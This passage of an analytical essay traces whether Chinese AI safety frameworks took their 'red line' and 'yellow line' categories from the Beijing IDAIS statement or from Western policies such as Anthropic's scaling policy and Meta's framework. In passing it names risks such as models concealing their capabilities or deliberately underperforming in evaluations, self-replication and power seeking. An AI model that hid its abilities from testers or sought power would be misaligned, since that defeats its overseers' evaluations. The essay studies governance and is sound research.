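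By May 2024, Anthropic was calling the same threshold a "yellow line". In *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, published on 20 May, the company promised to identify and publish "Red Line Capabilities", meaning abilities too dangerous for its current safeguards. It also promised either to show that its models lacked these abilities or to act as if the models had them, and to pause training if necessary. The post linked to a report on the tests of Claude 3 Opus.

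In a thread about the post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy*, a reader quoted estimates from the report. Anthropic's teams had guessed that if they spent three more months drawing out the model's abilities, there was a roughly 30 per cent chance it would pass the yellow line for autonomous replication, a 30 per cent chance it would pass at least one yellow line for weapons, and a 5 per cent chance it would pass the one for cyberattacks.

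A commenter who wrote as a member of Anthropic's staff said that yellow-line tests are easier to run than red-line tests, and that the company designs them so that a model that fails them would also fail the red-line tests. If a model passes the yellow-line tests, the commenter said, the company has to pause training and deployment until it has stronger safeguards or until new tests show that the model is still below the red line.

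Anthropic was therefore using both terms a little over six weeks before Zhou Bowen reportedly proposed yellow and red lines in July 2024. Zhou's laboratory cited Anthropic's policy that December, so its researchers knew the company's work by then. Anthropic is a more likely source of the yellow line than the later Venice statement. However, the laboratory did not copy the rule Anthropic attached to it, since Framework 1.0 does not require a developer in the yellow zone to stop training.

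Anthropic adopted the phrase "red line" ten weeks after the Beijing statement, so it may have passed from the dialogues to Anthropic rather than the reverse. However, Anthropic's post does not mention the dialogues, and the phrase is common in diplomacy.

### Chinese precedents

Chinese officials used the term "red line" long before it was applied to AI. Since the 2000s, the government has treated 1.8 billion mu (120 million hectares) as a red line below which the country's total farmland must not fall. Planners also draw "ecological red lines" around land that needs strict protection. These lines have a number or a map and an authority to enforce them, which the Beijing list lacks. "Bottom line" (底线), the term Wei Kai of CAICT paired with "red line" in July 2024, is just as familiar in official language.

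The colours are also familiar in China. Under the Emergency Response Law of 2007, Chinese authorities grade warnings of natural disasters, accidents and epidemics as blue, yellow, orange or red. A Chinese reader would understand that a yellow warning comes before a red one without having heard of Anthropic or the Venice dialogue. Finding 红线 ("red line") in a Chinese AI document is therefore very weak evidence that its authors knew the scientists' list.

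Some of the substance came from the Global AI Governance Initiative of 20 October 2023, in which the Chinese government called for AI that always remains under human control, testing according to the level of risk, and joint action against misuse by terrorists and organised criminals. The chair's statement at the 2026 World AI Conference repeated the calls for human control and for joint action against misuse, so its passage on terrorists need not have come from the London signatories. The initiative does not mention copying, self-improvement or power seeking, so it can explain why officials worry about control but not why a researcher would test for those particular dangers.

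Chinese researchers were already working on some of the categories. *The State of AI Safety in China*, a survey published on 14 May 2024, counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety over the previous six months. Work was growing on the misuse of AI in biology and chemistry and on ways to evaluate language models for "power-seeking" and "self-awareness". More than half of those six months fell before the Beijing meeting, and research takes time, so some of this work probably began independently of the red lines.

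### What counts as a fingerprint

A shared item is strong evidence of copying only if it would be unlikely to appear without copying. METR's summary allows a rough estimate of that likelihood. Eleven of the twelve companies list weapons, so a list written without knowledge of the Beijing statement would include them about 92 per cent of the time, while a list copied from the statement would almost always include them. Finding weapons on a list should therefore raise the odds of copying by a factor of only about 1.09 (1 / 0.92). For cyberattacks the factor is 1.2.

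Power seeking is different because none of the twelve companies lists it as a separate danger. If an author who had not seen the statement would include it one time in twenty, which is a guess, then finding it would raise the odds that the author copied the statement by up to twentyfold. Its absence would be evidence against copying. If a copier would keep power seeking seven times in ten, a copier would be about a third as likely to omit it as an author who had not seen the statement (0.3 / 0.95 ≈ 0.32).

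These figures are only illustrations, because the twelve companies read each other's policies and so are not independent cases, and a Chinese author's habits may differ from theirs. Still, the figures show why the official documents that name weapons and cyberattacks provide so little evidence about the dialogues. The table lists the features of the Beijing statement that should be harder to find elsewhere.

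| Feature of the Beijing statement | Earlier precedent | Where it survives in Chinese texts |
|---|---|---|
| The exact set of five lines | None known | The AI-45° Law paper, which credits IDAIS |
| Copying and self-improvement in one line, with "explicit human approval and assistance" | Both dangers, listed separately, in Shevlane and colleagues | Pan and colleagues, who quote the line |
| Power seeking as a line of its own | A behaviour on the second list of Shevlane and colleagues | The benchmark by Tong and colleagues, as a category of risk |
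| Deception about the other lines | Anthropic's concern about models that hide their abilities | No close match; TC260's third edition mentions deliberate underperformance in evaluations |

The first two features appear only in documents that name or quote the statement, so they add no evidence of a link beyond the citation itself. The third appears in a benchmark led by Zeng Yi, who signed the statement. That makes a link plausible, but Chinese groups were studying power seeking by spring 2024, and Shevlane and colleagues had cited 2021 research on it.

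The fourth category, models hiding their abilities, ought to be the best evidence of influence from the Beijing red lines, but the concern was not new. In September 2023, Anthropic warned that a misaligned model at its fourth safety level might "conceal its capabilities under certain testing regimes". The Beijing signatories turned this problem into a prohibition. A Chinese author could have learned of the problem from either source, so only a prohibition would suggest the Beijing red lines as the source, and TC260 described the problem without including one.

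### Fingerprints of other sources

Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework and tests contain features that the Beijing statement lacks, and several of these match older Western texts. Looking only for traces of the dialogues would miss these other possible sources.

Of the areas the laboratory tested, only persuasion and collusion have no counterpart on the Beijing list. In May 2023, Shevlane and colleagues had included persuasion among the capabilities and collusion among the behaviours. The laboratory also uses their heading "Persuasion & manipulation". Only two of the twelve companies in METR's summary name persuasion or manipulation, so this match is stronger evidence of a connection than a shared interest in cyberattacks. The version of Google DeepMind's framework that METR summarised includes "harmful manipulation", a phrase that also appears in the description of Framework 2.0's red lines.

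Framework 1.0's method of working backwards from unacceptable outcomes to threat scenarios also closely resembles that of the Frontier AI Framework, which the American company Meta published five months earlier, in February 2025. In the passages METR reproduces, Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of known biological weapons to people with little skill, and lists threat scenarios under each, such as small groups learning to carry out complex laboratory procedures. Its thresholds depend on how much a model helps someone carry out a scenario. None of the dialogue statements is structured this way.

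The framework's six stages are more ordinary. Alaga and colleagues found that company frameworks typically have four components: risk identification, assessment, mitigation and governance. They noted that international risk management standards contain them too. Framework 1.0 adds a stage for thresholds and splits assessment into analysis and evaluation. Alaga and colleagues also suggested that developers could consider the world in which they deploy a system, and could set separate red lines for open-sourcing it. The first idea resembles the deployment environment in the laboratory's E-T-C analysis, and Concordia AI and Z.AI later took up the second.

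The fourth dimension of their open-weight framework, a society's resilience, also has a precedent. Anthropic wrote in a footnote to its 2023 policy that a model might drop from the third safety level to the second if defences against biological or cyber threats improved. It added that a company must not relax merely because a competitor has released an equally dangerous model.

Together, these matches show that a drafter with the company policies and the 2023 literature could have produced almost the whole structure of the Shanghai framework without reading the Beijing statement. Any one match could be a coincidence, and good risk managers may reach similar designs on their own.

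### Three explanations

If the dialogues were the source, Chinese documents that appeared after March 2024 should keep some of the statement's oddities, and its categories should be rare in earlier Chinese work. The AI-45° Law paper fits this pattern, but most of the other evidence doesn't. The Shanghai tests left out power seeking and the special scope of the deception line, and the official texts seem to have named neither self-improvement nor deception until 2026. Drafters could have adapted what they borrowed, but that alone wouldn't explain why the result is so close to the company policies.

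The Beijing signatories and the Chinese drafters may instead have drawn on common sources. If so, both should mention the most commonly cited dangers, and the Chinese texts should contain items from the shared literature that the scientists left out, as they do with persuasion, collusion and threat scenarios. The Beijing list should also draw on earlier work, and Bengio's co-authorship of the 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues is strong evidence that it did.

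This explanation fits the citations poorly. Four researchers at the Shanghai laboratory listed the five Beijing lines in a paper that also cites Anthropic, which they would not have needed to do if they had found the dangers in Anthropic's policy. Pan and colleagues likewise quoted the Beijing text, although OpenAI's threshold was enough to support their claim.

The remaining possibility is that the categories came through several channels, including the dialogues. Authors would then cite the statement only some of the time, most often when someone involved had a personal connection to the meetings, and would combine it with methods from elsewhere. Most of the record fits this pattern. Two people signed the Venice statement and co-wrote the AI-45° Law paper three months later. The laboratory's test reports, however, rely on Western companies and evaluators.

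The theory that the dialogues were one channel of influence fits the record well, but it is very hard to refute because it allows for some influence in some places. It would also have fitted a record with twice as many citations or half as many. It would be wrong if the yellow line, the outcomes and the test methods all came from dialogue texts, or if nobody outside the meetings had ever used the Beijing statement. Pan's case is evidence against the second possibility, because the Fudan team had read the statement by October 2024, nine months before he signed anything.

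### Would the Chinese texts look different without the dialogues?

The first argument that the red lines had no real effect is that their categories were already available elsewhere. By the end of 2023, English-language publications that Chinese researchers read and cite covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication, self-improvement and deception. Zhipu could also have drawn on the Seoul commitments, and TC260 on the Global AI Governance Initiative. By 2026, escaped agents and hacking models were giving officials their own reasons to adopt such categories.

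The scientists at the Beijing meeting agreed on five prohibitions in two days, so they probably arrived with similar opinions. Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who attended, said there was "remarkable agreement" on the red lines, according to Silicon UK. The Chinese scientists would have written much the same things afterwards if the meeting had produced no text.

The best argument that the dialogues had an effect is consistent with nearly all of this. On this view, the dialogues gave Chinese authors a short list to cite, with respected Chinese names on it. *AI Safety in China #13* reported at the time that Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, was one of the signatories. A researcher in Shanghai who wanted to argue that no machine should copy itself could quote an American company's policy, which the company can rewrite at any time, or a statement that a former Chinese diplomat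 had signed alongside Bengio and Hinton. The statement is easier to defend to a university or a ministry.

Researchers do use the statement in this way. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (April 2025) supported its case with the Beijing red line on self-improvement, attributing it to "international scientists". It had just cited the policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon on the same danger, but those policies described a risk to manage, so the paper needed the scientists' statement to support the claim that there should be a red line.

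The authority had limits in China, however. The Shanghai laboratory's researchers cite Anthropic freely, so they did not need a Chinese endorsement to make an idea respectable among their peers. A statement signed by a former vice minister would have been most useful to officials, but the official documents credit the 2023 initiative. If the dialogues made these ideas easier to defend inside ministries, they did so in conversations that left no public record.

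A statement can also justify a prohibition without helping anyone to apply it. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* follows its citation with the complaint that "the criteria for meaningful human approval remain unclear". Researchers at the Shanghai laboratory faced the same difficulty when they moved from a position paper to experiments. They could quote the scientists on what AI must never do, but they had to turn to the companies for a test, a threshold or a rule about when to stop.
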